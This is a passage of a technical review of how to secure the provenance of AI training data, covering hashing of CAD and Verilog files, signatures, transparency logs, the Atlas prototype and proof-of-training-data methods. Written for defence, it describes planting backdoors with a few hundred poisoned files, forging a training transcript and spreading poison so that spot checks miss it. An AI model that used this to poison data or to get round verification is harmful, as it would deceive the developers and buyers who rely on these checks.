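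Later studies measured a different loss, from images that are no longer available. *LEMoN* (2024) reports that 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in DataComp's smallest set could be downloaded. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of attempted DataComp downloads succeeded, but only 39.6% produced usable images, mainly because many were too small. Neither gives a figure for hash mismatches, so the comparison between 2018 and 2023 is still the clearest measure of how much data is lost to the hash check itself.

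A maintainer can reduce the loss by checking the changed images and publishing new hashes for the good ones. The NSA guide recommends that maintainers periodically download their own datasets and remove or flag anything that has changed. It also recommends storing every resized or cropped version as a new entry with a note of the change. Maintainers need backups too, because a hash can't restore a lost file. *UMAMI* (2026), a dataset of food images, lost five pictures when other files overwrote them, and three more could be replaced only with similar-looking copies that had different bytes.

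Engineering archives can avoid most of these losses by hosting the files themselves. In *Public Battery Field Data*, Masse (2026) collected 37 public releases of records from batteries in vehicles, power grids and other real-world uses. The hosts had published hashes for 5,935 of the 7,209 files, and all of them matched. For three releases, however, the host builds a new archive for each download. The archive's bytes may differ even when its contents are identical, so a developer should hash the files inside it.

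### Same shape, different bytes

A CAD file can also change without any change to the part it describes. *Translating TPMS models to STEP files* (2024) explains that STEP, a standard format for exchanging CAD models, keeps metadata, such as the author and file name, separate from the geometry. Saving a model again typically updates the date in the metadata and may renumber the geometric entries. A mesh, which describes a surface as a set of triangles, can list them in any order. Moving the last triangle to the front of the list leaves the surface the same but completely changes the file's hash.

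Re-exporting can also change how a file describes the surface. *Learn the Solid, Not the File* (Jiang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) shows that one solid can have many valid descriptions. One program might store a cylinder's curved side as a single face, while another might split it in two or replace the exact cylinder with a spline, a general-purpose curved surface. *An Automated Approach for the Discovery of Interoperability* (2020) found that repeatedly reading and writing the same STEP model in one program also slightly changed its volume, surface area and centre, though the values usually settled by the third or fourth round.

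**Raw bytes.** Hashing the file exactly as it stands is the strictest option. It works for every format and detects any change an attacker makes, but it also rejects every re-export. It suits a finished archive that nobody is supposed to edit.

A program can convert each design to a canonical form, so that equivalent files become identical, before hashing it. For a mesh, it could sort the corner points by their coordinates, renumber the triangles to match, and sort the triangles. For Verilog, it could remove comments and standardise the spacing, as Wang and colleagues' pipeline does. But some chip-design tools act on instructions written in comments, so removing comments can hide a change to the circuit.

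A canonical form also helps remove duplicates. *CHICO* (2026), a dataset of records from cultural heritage collections, uses exact hashes to find related images, but these usually miss near-duplicates, according to its documentation. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned Verilog modules could copy one module 250 times and change a comment in each copy. The copies would have different raw hashes but the same canonical hash.

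CAD solids are harder. Jiang and colleagues designed a canonical form to give neural networks consistent inputs, not for hashing. Their program merges neighbouring faces that belong to the same surface, and measures positions from the part's own centre and main axes. In tests on 3,000 solids, it recovered the same arrangement of surfaces for 99.9% after they cut the faces up differently. But when they rewrote the surfaces as splines, the measurements no longer matched exactly. In a typical solid, the largest difference was 0.0007 standard deviations, which is negligible for a neural network but enough to change a hash.

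Rounding removes most of these differences, but not all. If a program rounds to 0.01 mm, 10.0049 becomes 10.00 and 10.0051 becomes 10.01. Suppose a re-export shifts every coordinate by a thousandth of the rounding step. Each coordinate then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of rounding differently, so a part with 1,000 independent coordinates has about a 63% chance of failing the check.

**Fuzzy geometric matching.** A program can instead compare two shapes and accept differences within a chosen tolerance. This still works after a file is re-exported, but it requires a trusted copy of the original shape, not just its hash. Izadyar, Madduri and Schneider (2025) used an even looser test in *Better STEP, a format and dataset for boundary representation*. After converting CAD datasets from STEP to another format, they assessed the converted data on four standard tasks, including surface reconstruction.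 Such tests can expose a faulty conversion but could easily miss a few altered parts in a large collection.

### What tolerance gives away

An attacker can make any change that a check does not detect. Suppose a bracket has a volume of 50,000 mm³ and an inner corner rounded to a radius of 1 mm along a length of 20 mm. Making the corner sharp removes (1 − π/4) × 1² × 20 ≈ 4.3 mm³ of metal, or 0.009% of the volume. This change would pass a check that allowed the volume to vary by 0.01%, even though a sharp corner makes the bracket more likely to crack. Measuring the greatest distance between the original and altered surfaces would work better, because they are about 0.4 mm apart at the corner.

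The developer has to set the tolerance independently of the file. A STEP file can state its own tolerance, but anyone who alters the shape can alter the stated tolerance too.

Canonical forms also discard information. Jiang and colleagues rescale every solid to the same surface area, so a hash of the result couldn't distinguish a bolt from a copy scaled to 90%. A canonical form for manufacturing would have to keep the dimensions.

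Even details that don't affect the part may affect a model. Jiang and colleagues cut up the faces, rotated the solids and rewrote the surfaces as splines, without changing any shapes. One widely used network's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 0.6%. An attacker might therefore be able to use a pattern of face cuts as a trigger, as Tran and colleagues used code formatting, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this. A developer who hashes a canonical form should train the model on that form rather than the original files, so that the details the hash leaves out don't reach the model.

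Perceptual hashes are designed to stay the same after small changes to an image, such as resizing, so they would accept many images that a SHA-256 check rejects. But Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

### The cost of hashing

SHA-256 normally processes a file in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size they give as 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), compared with 34 seconds to save it. The slowest hash therefore ran at about 330 megabytes per second. At that speed, hashing The Well's 15 terabytes would take about 12½ hours, though several processors could share the work. That is short compared with the months its simulations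 may have taken, but it would be a burden for a developer who wants to check the data before every training run.

Sentry speeds this up by hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. It divides a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many of them at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The fastest version was 11 times as fast as the CPU for SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, and 269 times as fast for SHA-3, a newer function.

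Training programs usually shuffle their data, but the root of a Merkle tree depends on the order of its leaves. For datasets, Sentry adds up the hashes of the samples, a method called lattice hashing. The four toy leaves add up in any order to 17 + 42 + 8 + 63 = 130, or 30 if only the last two digits are kept. Sentry does the same with 64-byte hashes and keeps a separate total for each data supplier.

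Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. In batches of 32, checking the data took 13% of the loading and preparation time for the images and 5% for the texts, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU. Storing a hash for every sample increased the size of the datasets by 6.5% and 5%. The storage overhead would be much smaller for engineering files, since a 64-byte hash is less than 0.01% of the size of a one-megabyte CAD model. Both datasets were far smaller than a large solver archive, so the timings may not apply to one.

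Sentry's dataset check can't finish until the last batch, so the model may already have trained on altered data by the time the check fails. Dahme's design avoids this by checking the root before training, which requires an extra pass through the data. Sentry also appears to leave labels out of the hash. Gan and Ghodsi say they compute it from the raw data, and in the image tests each block was exactly the size of one picture. If the hash does omit labels, the check would have missed Dahme's 48 changed labels.

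### Sound data, known authors, genuine hashes

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but the file may already have been wrong. Dahme builds the tree after producing the spectrograms, and the preprint's list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company. If that company had relabelled the trucks before Dahme built the tree, the tree would have protected the false labels. Data can also be unsound without any dishonesty. Every published hash in Masse's collection matched, but one release mixes measured battery voltages with unlabelled outputs from its authors' own model.

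A hash also does not show who made a file. Computing one requires no secret, so an attacker who poisons an archive can calculate a valid root for the poisoned version as easily as the laboratory can for the clean one.

The reference hash might itself be false. If a server stores both the files and their hashes, an intruder who can replace the files can probably replace the hashes too. Carlini and colleagues warn that a compromised maintainer could give different users different datasets, and each user's copy would match the hashes supplied with it.

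Masse calculated hashes for the 1,274 files whose hosts had published none. Later users can confirm that they have the same copies as Masse, but not that those copies are what the original researchers released. To confirm that, they would need a hash that the researchers had approved, from a place where an attacker could not have changed it.

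## What do signatures and provenance ledgers add?

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file, which a hash alone does not. The signer makes signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the linked public key. Signing programs apply the secret key to the file's hash because the hash is short.

RSA is a widely used signature method. Suppose a laboratory picks two prime numbers, 11 and 17, and keeps them secret. It publishes their product, 187, and the number 3. To sign the toy dataset whose root was 90, the laboratory needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 90 when divided by 187. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily calculate that this number is 62. A developer checks the signature by working out 62 × 62 × 62 = 238,328 and dividing by 187, which leaves a remainder of 90. If someone alters a file and the root becomes 11, the signature no longer matches. In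 real RSA the product has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find its primes with an ordinary computer.

A signature ties the hash to a key but doesn't identify the key's owner. For that, a trusted authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a named laboratory. Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, issues a certificate when the user logs in with an existing account. The certificate lasts only a few minutes, so the user doesn't have to guard a secret key for years.

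A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through template files that publishers often leave unsigned, and notes that signing and checking the whole release would prevent it. A simulation archive would have the same weakness if its publisher signed the solutions but not the table of their viscosities.

### Attestations

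An attestation is a signed statement about a file, such as a description of how it was made. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for AI security, describes three kinds of claim: that a file has a certain hash, that somebody made it from certain inputs by a certain process, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim includes the name of the party that makes it.

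Many tools use a format called in-toto. Gan and Ghodsi describe how Sigstore packages it in three layers. The innermost is the statement, which lists the files and their hashes. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key that a checker needs. For one entry in an archive of dye simulations, the statement might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
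| Sample | Case 0417 |
| Starting field | Hash of the file |
| Solver | Version 4.2, with the hash of the program |
| Build | Compiler, compiler settings and processor type |
| Physical parameter | ν = 0.02 |
| Result | Hash of the solution file |
| Signer and date | The laboratory's solver service, 3 March 2026 |

Suppose an attacker uses Liu and Liang's relinking to pair case 0417 with the stored solution for ν = 0.8. That solution has a genuine attestation, but the attestation lists the parameter as 0.8, so the training program can reject the pair. The bump that serves as the trigger also changes the hash of the starting field. The program has to compare the parameter and the hash with what the developer asked for, because a program that checked only the solution's signature would accept the pair.

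CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter a file between its creation and its publication. In a simulation archive, the solver service should therefore sign its results as it writes them. To save time, it can sign one Merkle root for a whole batch of statements. If the laboratory signs only the finished archive, an attacker who controls the packaging software can relink the solutions before the archive is signed, and the altered archive will still get a valid signature.

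### Repeating the process

Other people may need the compiler settings in the example to reproduce a file exactly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies compressed language models, which people use because they run on ordinary computers. The original developer may sign the full-size model, but someone else usually makes the compressed copy, and the original signature doesn't cover it. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but that wouldn't show that it was faithful to the original.

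Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression, partly because the file format has no field for the compiler and processor. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the files in one popular format from the published information alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, seven of the eight files matched the originals exactly on one common type of processor, and five did on another.

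The differences came from how computers round numbers during long calculations. Solvers also round, so a developer who reruns a simulation on a different machine may get slightly different results even if the original entry is honest. The attestation should record enough about the machine to repeat the run exactly, or the developer has to accept results that match within a tolerance.

### A log that only grows

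A laboratory could sign different versions of its archive for different customers, or replace an old version and deny it existed. A transparency log, which is an append-only list of signed statements, makes either much harder to hide. The entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs and publishes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a statement is in the log, just as it shows that a file is in a dataset. A consistency proof shows that the operator hasn't changed or removed any older entries. Suppose a log's first four entries are the toy leaves 17, 42, 8 and 63, with the root 90. The operator then adds two entries, 25 and 71. The same rule (3 × left + 7 × right, last two digits) gives 75 + 497 = 572, so they combine to 72. Combining the old root with 72 gives 270 + 504 = 774, so the new root is 74.

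Anyone who saved the old root, 90, needs only the 72 to confirm that the new log begins with the same four entries. If the operator had secretly changed the third entry from 8 to 9, the new root would be 37. With a real hash function, the operator couldn't find any value that combines with 90 to give that root.

These proofs are useful only if people request them and compare the results. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show each customer a different one. Each log would pass its own consistency checks, so the customers would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. The log also doesn't prevent false entries. If a thief signs a poisoned archive in a laboratory's name, everyone can see the entry, but probably only the laboratory would know that it hadn't signed the archive. The laboratory, or a service working for it, therefore has to watch the log.

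### One operator or several firms

A single organisation can run a log cheaply, and can add entries quickly because it doesn't have to consult anyone. Independent witnesses can make the log more trustworthy by signing each new root after checking a consistency proof from the last root they signed. Web browsers already rely on logs like this to expose wrongly issued website certificates. For a public solver archive with one publisher and thousands of users, few arrangements would work better. However, the operator can refuse an entry or shut the log down, and users may discover cheating only after it has happened.

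A blockchain shared by several firms reduces these risks. Each firm keeps a copy of the record, and a new entry counts only when enough firms agree to it. Under the usual voting methods, *n* firms can tolerate *f* dishonest ones if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so four firms can tolerate one dishonest firm and seven can tolerate two.

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer, an engine supplier, a materials laboratory and an airline pool their fatigue tests. If a part cracks in service, any of them might want to change or hide an old result, so none would want another to control the log. With a shared blockchain, no single member can rewrite the record or keep an entry out of it, although enough of them could still collude to do so. The members also have to run four sets of servers and agree on who may join. That effort makes sense for rivals who may end up in a dispute, but most public archives don't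 need it. Neither a shared blockchain nor a log controlled by one member checks whether a test result was true when it was entered.

### Atlas, step by step

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combined attestations and a log with protected hardware. Their prototype, built at Intel Labs, follows a model from its data to its use:

1. A program running alongside the training software hashes every file that goes in, such as a dataset or a settings file, and every file that comes out.
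2. The training software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that shields it from the machine's operator. The hardware measures the firmware and software, so that others can compare them with the expected versions.
3. When the work is finished, the program writes an attestation that lists the hashes and the operations, and signs it with a key generated in the protected area.
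4. The attestation includes the hash of each input's own attestation. The model's record therefore leads back to the dataset's record, and from there to the records of its sources.
5. The program adds the attestation to a transparency log, a modified version of Sigstore's.
6. Before anyone uses the output, a verification service checks the signatures and hashes, then the recorded operations, and then the earlier records, as far back as the user requires.

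In preliminary tests, the team used Atlas while fine-tuning two kinds of language model. It added less than 8% overhead to training, mostly from writing the records. Reusing earlier checks and running others in parallel reduced verification time by up to 50%. The team reports only these upper limits and promises fuller measurements later. The paper's security analysis explains why attacks should fail but doesn't report any attempted attacks.

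Atlas depends on hardware without known flaws and an honest transparency service, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines. Spoczynski and colleagues also found it difficult to extend the protection to graphics processors, which developers use to train most large models, including many surrogates.

### Tools and standards in use

Developers can sign datasets with existing software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for listing the hashes of many related files and signing the whole list. The format was designed for models but can include datasets. As of June 2025, fields for describing a model's training data were still only planned.

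| Tool or standard | What it does | Does it cover datasets? |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | Issues short-lived certificates and logs signatures | Yes, it can sign any file |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Signs a list of file hashes | Yes, alongside a model |
| in-toto | Provides a format for signed statements and checks the order of steps | Yes, for any file |
| SLSA | Grades how well a producer protects and documents a software build | Not specifically, but some developers have applied it to model training |
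| Content Credentials | Attaches a signed history to photographs and other media | Yes, with adaptation, as in Atlas |
| Croissant | Describes a dataset, its sources and its processing | Yes, this is its purpose |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | List the components of a product, including an AI model | Yes, as components |

Adoption is clearest for models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. When a user uploaded a model, the site automatically signed it in the user's name and logged the signature.

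This is convenient, but it means the site also confirms who the user is. An intruder who took over its login system could sign a poisoned file as any user, and the best chance of noticing would be for the real user to watch the log. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if the distributor has no control over the producer's identity or keys and whoever uses the model checks the signature, although CoSAI claims that signing eliminates this risk completely.

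Many users don't check signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that producers have begun to sign their models, but that signatures are still checked manually when a model is put into service. Delay is no longer a good reason to skip the check. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate check afterwards. Solver archives are also large downloads, so the same approach should suit them.

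For datasets, the largest adoption figure is for Croissant, a format for describing them. MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind the format, reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions. Version 1.1, published in early 2026, can list the sources and processing steps that produced a file or a single record, and who was responsible. The 700,000 figure doesn't show how many descriptions include this history. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that requires Croissant files for dataset papers, found that few authors filled in the optional fields, which include provenance. Users also need a separate signature to know who wrote a Croissant description.

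An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and only 39% of the bills named a dataset. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the results show how much publishers had disclosed, not how many publishers issue their own bills.

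Contributors to public repositories can also sign each change, called a commit, but most don't. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of contributors to the projects it covered had ever signed a commit. These figures are somewhat old and cover software and models rather than engineering archives.

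### What the joint guidance asks for

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies recommends most of these measures for data used in AI. It advises organisations to record the origins of their data, and every change to it, in a signed, append-only database that no single party can alter undetected. The original data should have a signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the new version.

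The agencies want these signatures to be quantum-resistant. A large enough quantum computer could find the secret primes behind an RSA key and forge its owner's signature. No such machine exists yet, but engineering records may have to remain trustworthy for the decades an aircraft or a bridge is in service. An early log entry can also help, because it shows that a signature existed before anyone could have forged it, if the log itself stays secure.

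Buyers should also consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. This is a weak promise, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly say it knows of none. The agencies partly deal with this by asking suppliers to describe how they filter their data and to provide test results.

Finally, the developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the guidance recommends aborting the training and auditing the whole database. An attacker could use this rule to delay a project by damaging one file, so the developer needs a clean backup. Even so, a delay is usually better than a model with a hidden fault. The guidance isn't legally binding.

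### Recalling a poisoned source

A provenance ledger is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a laboratory learns that an intruder controlled one of its computers for two weeks in March, and that the 1,200 solver runs from that period may be false. The ledger contains these records:

| Record | Inputs listed in its attestation | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Archive A, February version | Runs 1 to 4,000 | No |
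| Archive A, April version | Runs 1 to 5,200 | Yes, it contains the 1,200 suspect runs |
| Archive B | April version of A, converted to a coarser grid | Yes |
| Surrogate 1 | February version of A | No |
| Surrogate 2 | Archive B | Yes |
| Surrogate 3 | Surrogate 2, fine-tuned on a company's own tests | Yes |

The laboratory follows the records forwards from the suspect runs. Comparing file hashes would have identified only the April version of A, because converting the grid changed every file in B. The chain of attestations leads to surrogate 3 even if the company that made it has never heard of the laboratory. The owner of surrogate 1 can keep using it.

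The ledger doesn't show whether the 1,200 runs are poisoned. The laboratory could rerun them on a clean machine and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If some are wrong, the safest remedy is to replace them and retrain surrogates 2 and 3 from scratch, since further training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place.

A recall misses anyone who used the data without recording it, which at present would be most people. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets, and 29.6% declared a base model. The proportion declaring datasets is probably higher among models people actually use, since Erfan and colleagues found 39% in more popular repositories, but a search would still miss more than half of those models. Declarations are also voluntary, so someone who knowingly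 used poisoned data could leave it out.

### Stolen keys and false statements

Someone who steals a laboratory's secret key can sign poisoned files that pass every signature check. The laboratory can revoke the key, but this casts doubt on everything signed with it. A log reduces the damage by showing which signatures came before the theft, if the laboratory can find out when it happened. Short-lived certificates leave no long-term key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the signer's login account can request a new certificate.

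In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's software during the build, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI gives the attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys, but it is a better example of a company unknowingly signing a bad file, which better protection of the key wouldn't have prevented.

A supplier can also lie, so CoSAI says users should decide whose statements to trust, and should trust a supplier less if one of its statements turns out to be false. The risk of losing trust gives an established laboratory a strong reason to be careful, but it hardly deters a stranger who can open a new account for each poisoned Verilog module.

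A ledger also can't verify anything that happened before its first entry. The CAD models in ABC came from online repositories, and a maintainer who signs the collection today can't add signatures from the people who drew the parts. The first entry can only show what the collection contained on that day. Maintainers of new solver archives can avoid this gap by signing from the first run. For some older archives, they can close part of it by rerunning the cases, which isn't possible with old sensor records.

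### Confidential and deleted data

Chip companies and aircraft manufacturers won't publish their designs in a public log, but they can publish hashes. A hash normally reveals nothing about a large file, but it can reveal the contents of a short one. If a record contains only a load rating in whole newtons, up to 100,000, a rival can hash every possible value in less than a second and find the match. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps that number secret.

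Names and dates can reveal secrets too. Competitors who see a run of entries from a turbine laboratory, each naming the same engine manufacturer, might infer that a new engine is in development. The companies could let only auditors read the log, but then fewer people would be watching it.

An append-only record also conflicts with any duty to delete data. A customer's licence for test results may expire, or vehicle recordings may contain drivers' locations. The joint guidance accepts that organisations may need to delete old material from the database, but doesn't explain how to do this without breaking the record. The simplest solution is to keep the files elsewhere and put only their hashes in the ledger. The organisation can then erase a file, along with the random number that protected its hash, and leave the entry in place. Nobody can then inspect the file for poison, and erasing it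 doesn't remove its effect on models already trained on it. The organisation can still use the entry to find those models.

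## Can a developer prove which data a model was trained on?

Suppose a supplier sells a surrogate model for airflow and says that it was trained only on a signed solver archive. The buyer can check the signatures on the archive and the model, but neither shows that the supplier trained the model on that archive. The supplier might have used something else, or the archive plus a few hundred other files. A ledger of the training doesn't prove what data was used either. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that uses chained hashes, and points out that it shows only that nobody has altered the records, not that the training was done correctly.

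To convince the buyer, the supplier could let somebody re-run part of the training, do the training on hardware that signs a record of it, or provide a mathematical proof of every step.

### Re-running part of the training

In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer keeps a transcript of the training. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the transcript contains checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training), a list of the examples used to reach each one, and details such as the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. A verifier picks a few segments between checkpoints, repeats that part of the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

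The re-run never matches the transcript exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. The verifier therefore divides the mismatch by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If a model had a single weight that went from 2.00 to 2.50 in the transcript and from 2.00 to 2.49 in the re-run, the error would be 0.01 ÷ 0.495, or about 2%.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, so they only had to stop forgers who do less computing than the original training took. A developer with something to hide might be willing to do more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe several ways to forge a transcript:

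- Choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones.
- Design or reorder the training examples so that they push the weights towards the chosen result.
- Join the start of one training run to the end of another, which leaves out the data from the second run's early stages.
- Hide the jump at the join by inserting weighted averages of the two models.

Their own method, proof-of-training-data, takes away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer hashes all the examples and combines the hashes with a short random number to make a seed:

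seed = *H*( *H*(*d₁*) ‖ *H*(*d₂*) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*dₙ*) ‖ random number )

A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order, so nobody can design examples to suit the weights at a particular moment. This also makes it very hard to find a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

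The developer then gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints. To test every segment with little compute, the verifier measures how much better the model predicts a training example than unseen text. This advantage normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example. The averaged checkpoints in a forged transcript don't show the peak, because no training produced them.

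Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also checked published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they sampled 1% of the data, the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, and re-running each one would add another 5.6%.

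The verifier has to keep the supplier's data and weights secret, and needs hardware that can reproduce the training. The tests are statistical, and Choi and colleagues say the tests are not provably robust.

### Trusted hardware

Hardware attestation, as in the Atlas prototype, runs training in a protected area of a processor and produces a signed statement linking the hashes of the input files to the finished model. If the buyer has checked that the training program reads only the files it lists, the statement also shows that no other files were used. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area, but doesn't need to see the data. In Atlas, attestation added less than 8% to training time.

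Training can also run on ordinary hardware, with only the checking done on trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, then repeats a sample of the calculations on trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, OpenRTLSet's 131,000 Verilog modules would need roughly 11 to 19 terabytes.

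In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) protected only the program that selects the data and records the training, and reported an overhead of 3% to 6%. They used mathematical proofs instead for the calculations that follow data selection.

### A few hundred extra files

The low-compute test in proof-of-training-data can't detect added examples, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test for. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more from GitHub. In both cases the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount in that segment, and a re-run gave visibly different weights.

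The 5% addition, about 25 million tokens, was the smallest that Choi and colleagues tried, and they don't report the minimum their method can detect. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which contained 420,000 tokens. That is about one-sixtieth as many, and fewer than GPT-2 processed in one of its 18,000 training steps. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors planted with small additions.

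If an attacker put all the poison in one of the 18 segments, a verifier who re-ran three at random would have only a one-in-six chance of re-running the poisoned one. If the attacker spread the poison evenly, every segment would contain some, but each would gain only about 0.005% more text, and hardware differences could easily hide the effect. The attacker could also remove a clean example for each poisoned one they added, so that the weights moved a normal distance. A separate test looks for missing examples, but the smallest change in the experiments was again 5%.

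Even an exact check can miss an addition if it covers only some of the training steps. Akgül and colleagues report that checking 10% of steps caught tampering more than 99% of the time within two rounds of training. If the checks were random and independent, that detection rate would require at least 44 altered steps, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%. If an attacker altered only one step, the same check would miss it 90% of the time.

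Choi and colleagues reject full retraining for large language models because of the cost, but many engineering models are small enough to retrain. Liu and Liang's one-dimensional surrogates were trained on only 1,000 cases, so a buyer with access to the archive could retrain the model in full and use the result instead of the supplier's model.

### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. Many zero-knowledge proof systems for neural networks use a method called sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is such a sum.

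Suppose the developer claims that 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The verifier can check this in two rounds:

1. The developer adds up the two values of *y* and sends the result, 2 + 7*x*. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value, say *x* = 5, which gives 37. The developer sends the original formula with *x* = 5, which is 11 + 15*y*. With *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, this gives 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
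3. The verifier picks another random value, say *y* = 4, which gives 71. The original formula also gives 71 for *x* = 5 and *y* = 4, so the claim holds.

A developer who claimed 12 would have to send a false formula, such as 2 + 8*x*. At *x* = 5 this gives 42 instead of 37, and the developer would need another false formula to support it. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so the developer can get away with the lie in a round only if the verifier happens to pick that point. In many real systems the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so hitting that point by chance is practically impossible. A sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds.

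In a real proof, the formula contains private weights and data, so the developer first commits to them with a short value, much like a hash, and then proves the formula's value at the point the verifier chooses. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Akgül and colleagues apply such proofs to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small additional matrices. For a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or 16.8 million in all, a LoRA addition of rank 8 (a measure of its size) has only 65,536. The proof works as follows:

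1. Before training, the developer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting weights, and a hash of the training settings and data rules.
2. A program selects each batch of examples, either from a public seed or secretly.
3. For every training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the dataset, that the update followed the settings, and that the step began with the weights the previous one produced.
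4. The developer combines the proofs until only one remains.
5. The verifier checks that proof against the published values.

A full check also catches small additions, which a partial check can miss. An extra file would not be in the Merkle tree, and an extra training step would break the chain of weights.

Generating the proofs took 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for texts of 2,048 tokens on a server with several large graphics processors. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds. The proof system requires simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

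These figures need caution. The paper never names the original model or gives its size. It also describes one pass through the data as 10,000 steps, but 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take only about 3,100. The proof allows small rounding errors at every step, and the paper doesn't measure how far a dishonest developer could shift the model by using the full allowance each time.

### The cost for larger models

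Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, also prove each step of LoRA fine-tuning, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop zkLoRA, later measured it under its new name, VeriLoRA, on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory:

| Parameters | Tokens per step | Time to prove a step | Time to check it | Proving time compared with ordinary training |
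|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 5,000 times |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 9,000 times |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 11,100 times |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 47 s | No comparable figure |

The proof must cover every intermediate value in the training computation, using a kind of arithmetic that graphics processors handle slowly. Suppose a company fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on all of OpenRTLSet, one module per step, at 512 tokens each. Proving one pass through the dataset would take about 115 days on one processor. Checking the proofs one at a time would take nearly four more weeks, though methods for combining proofs could shorten this.

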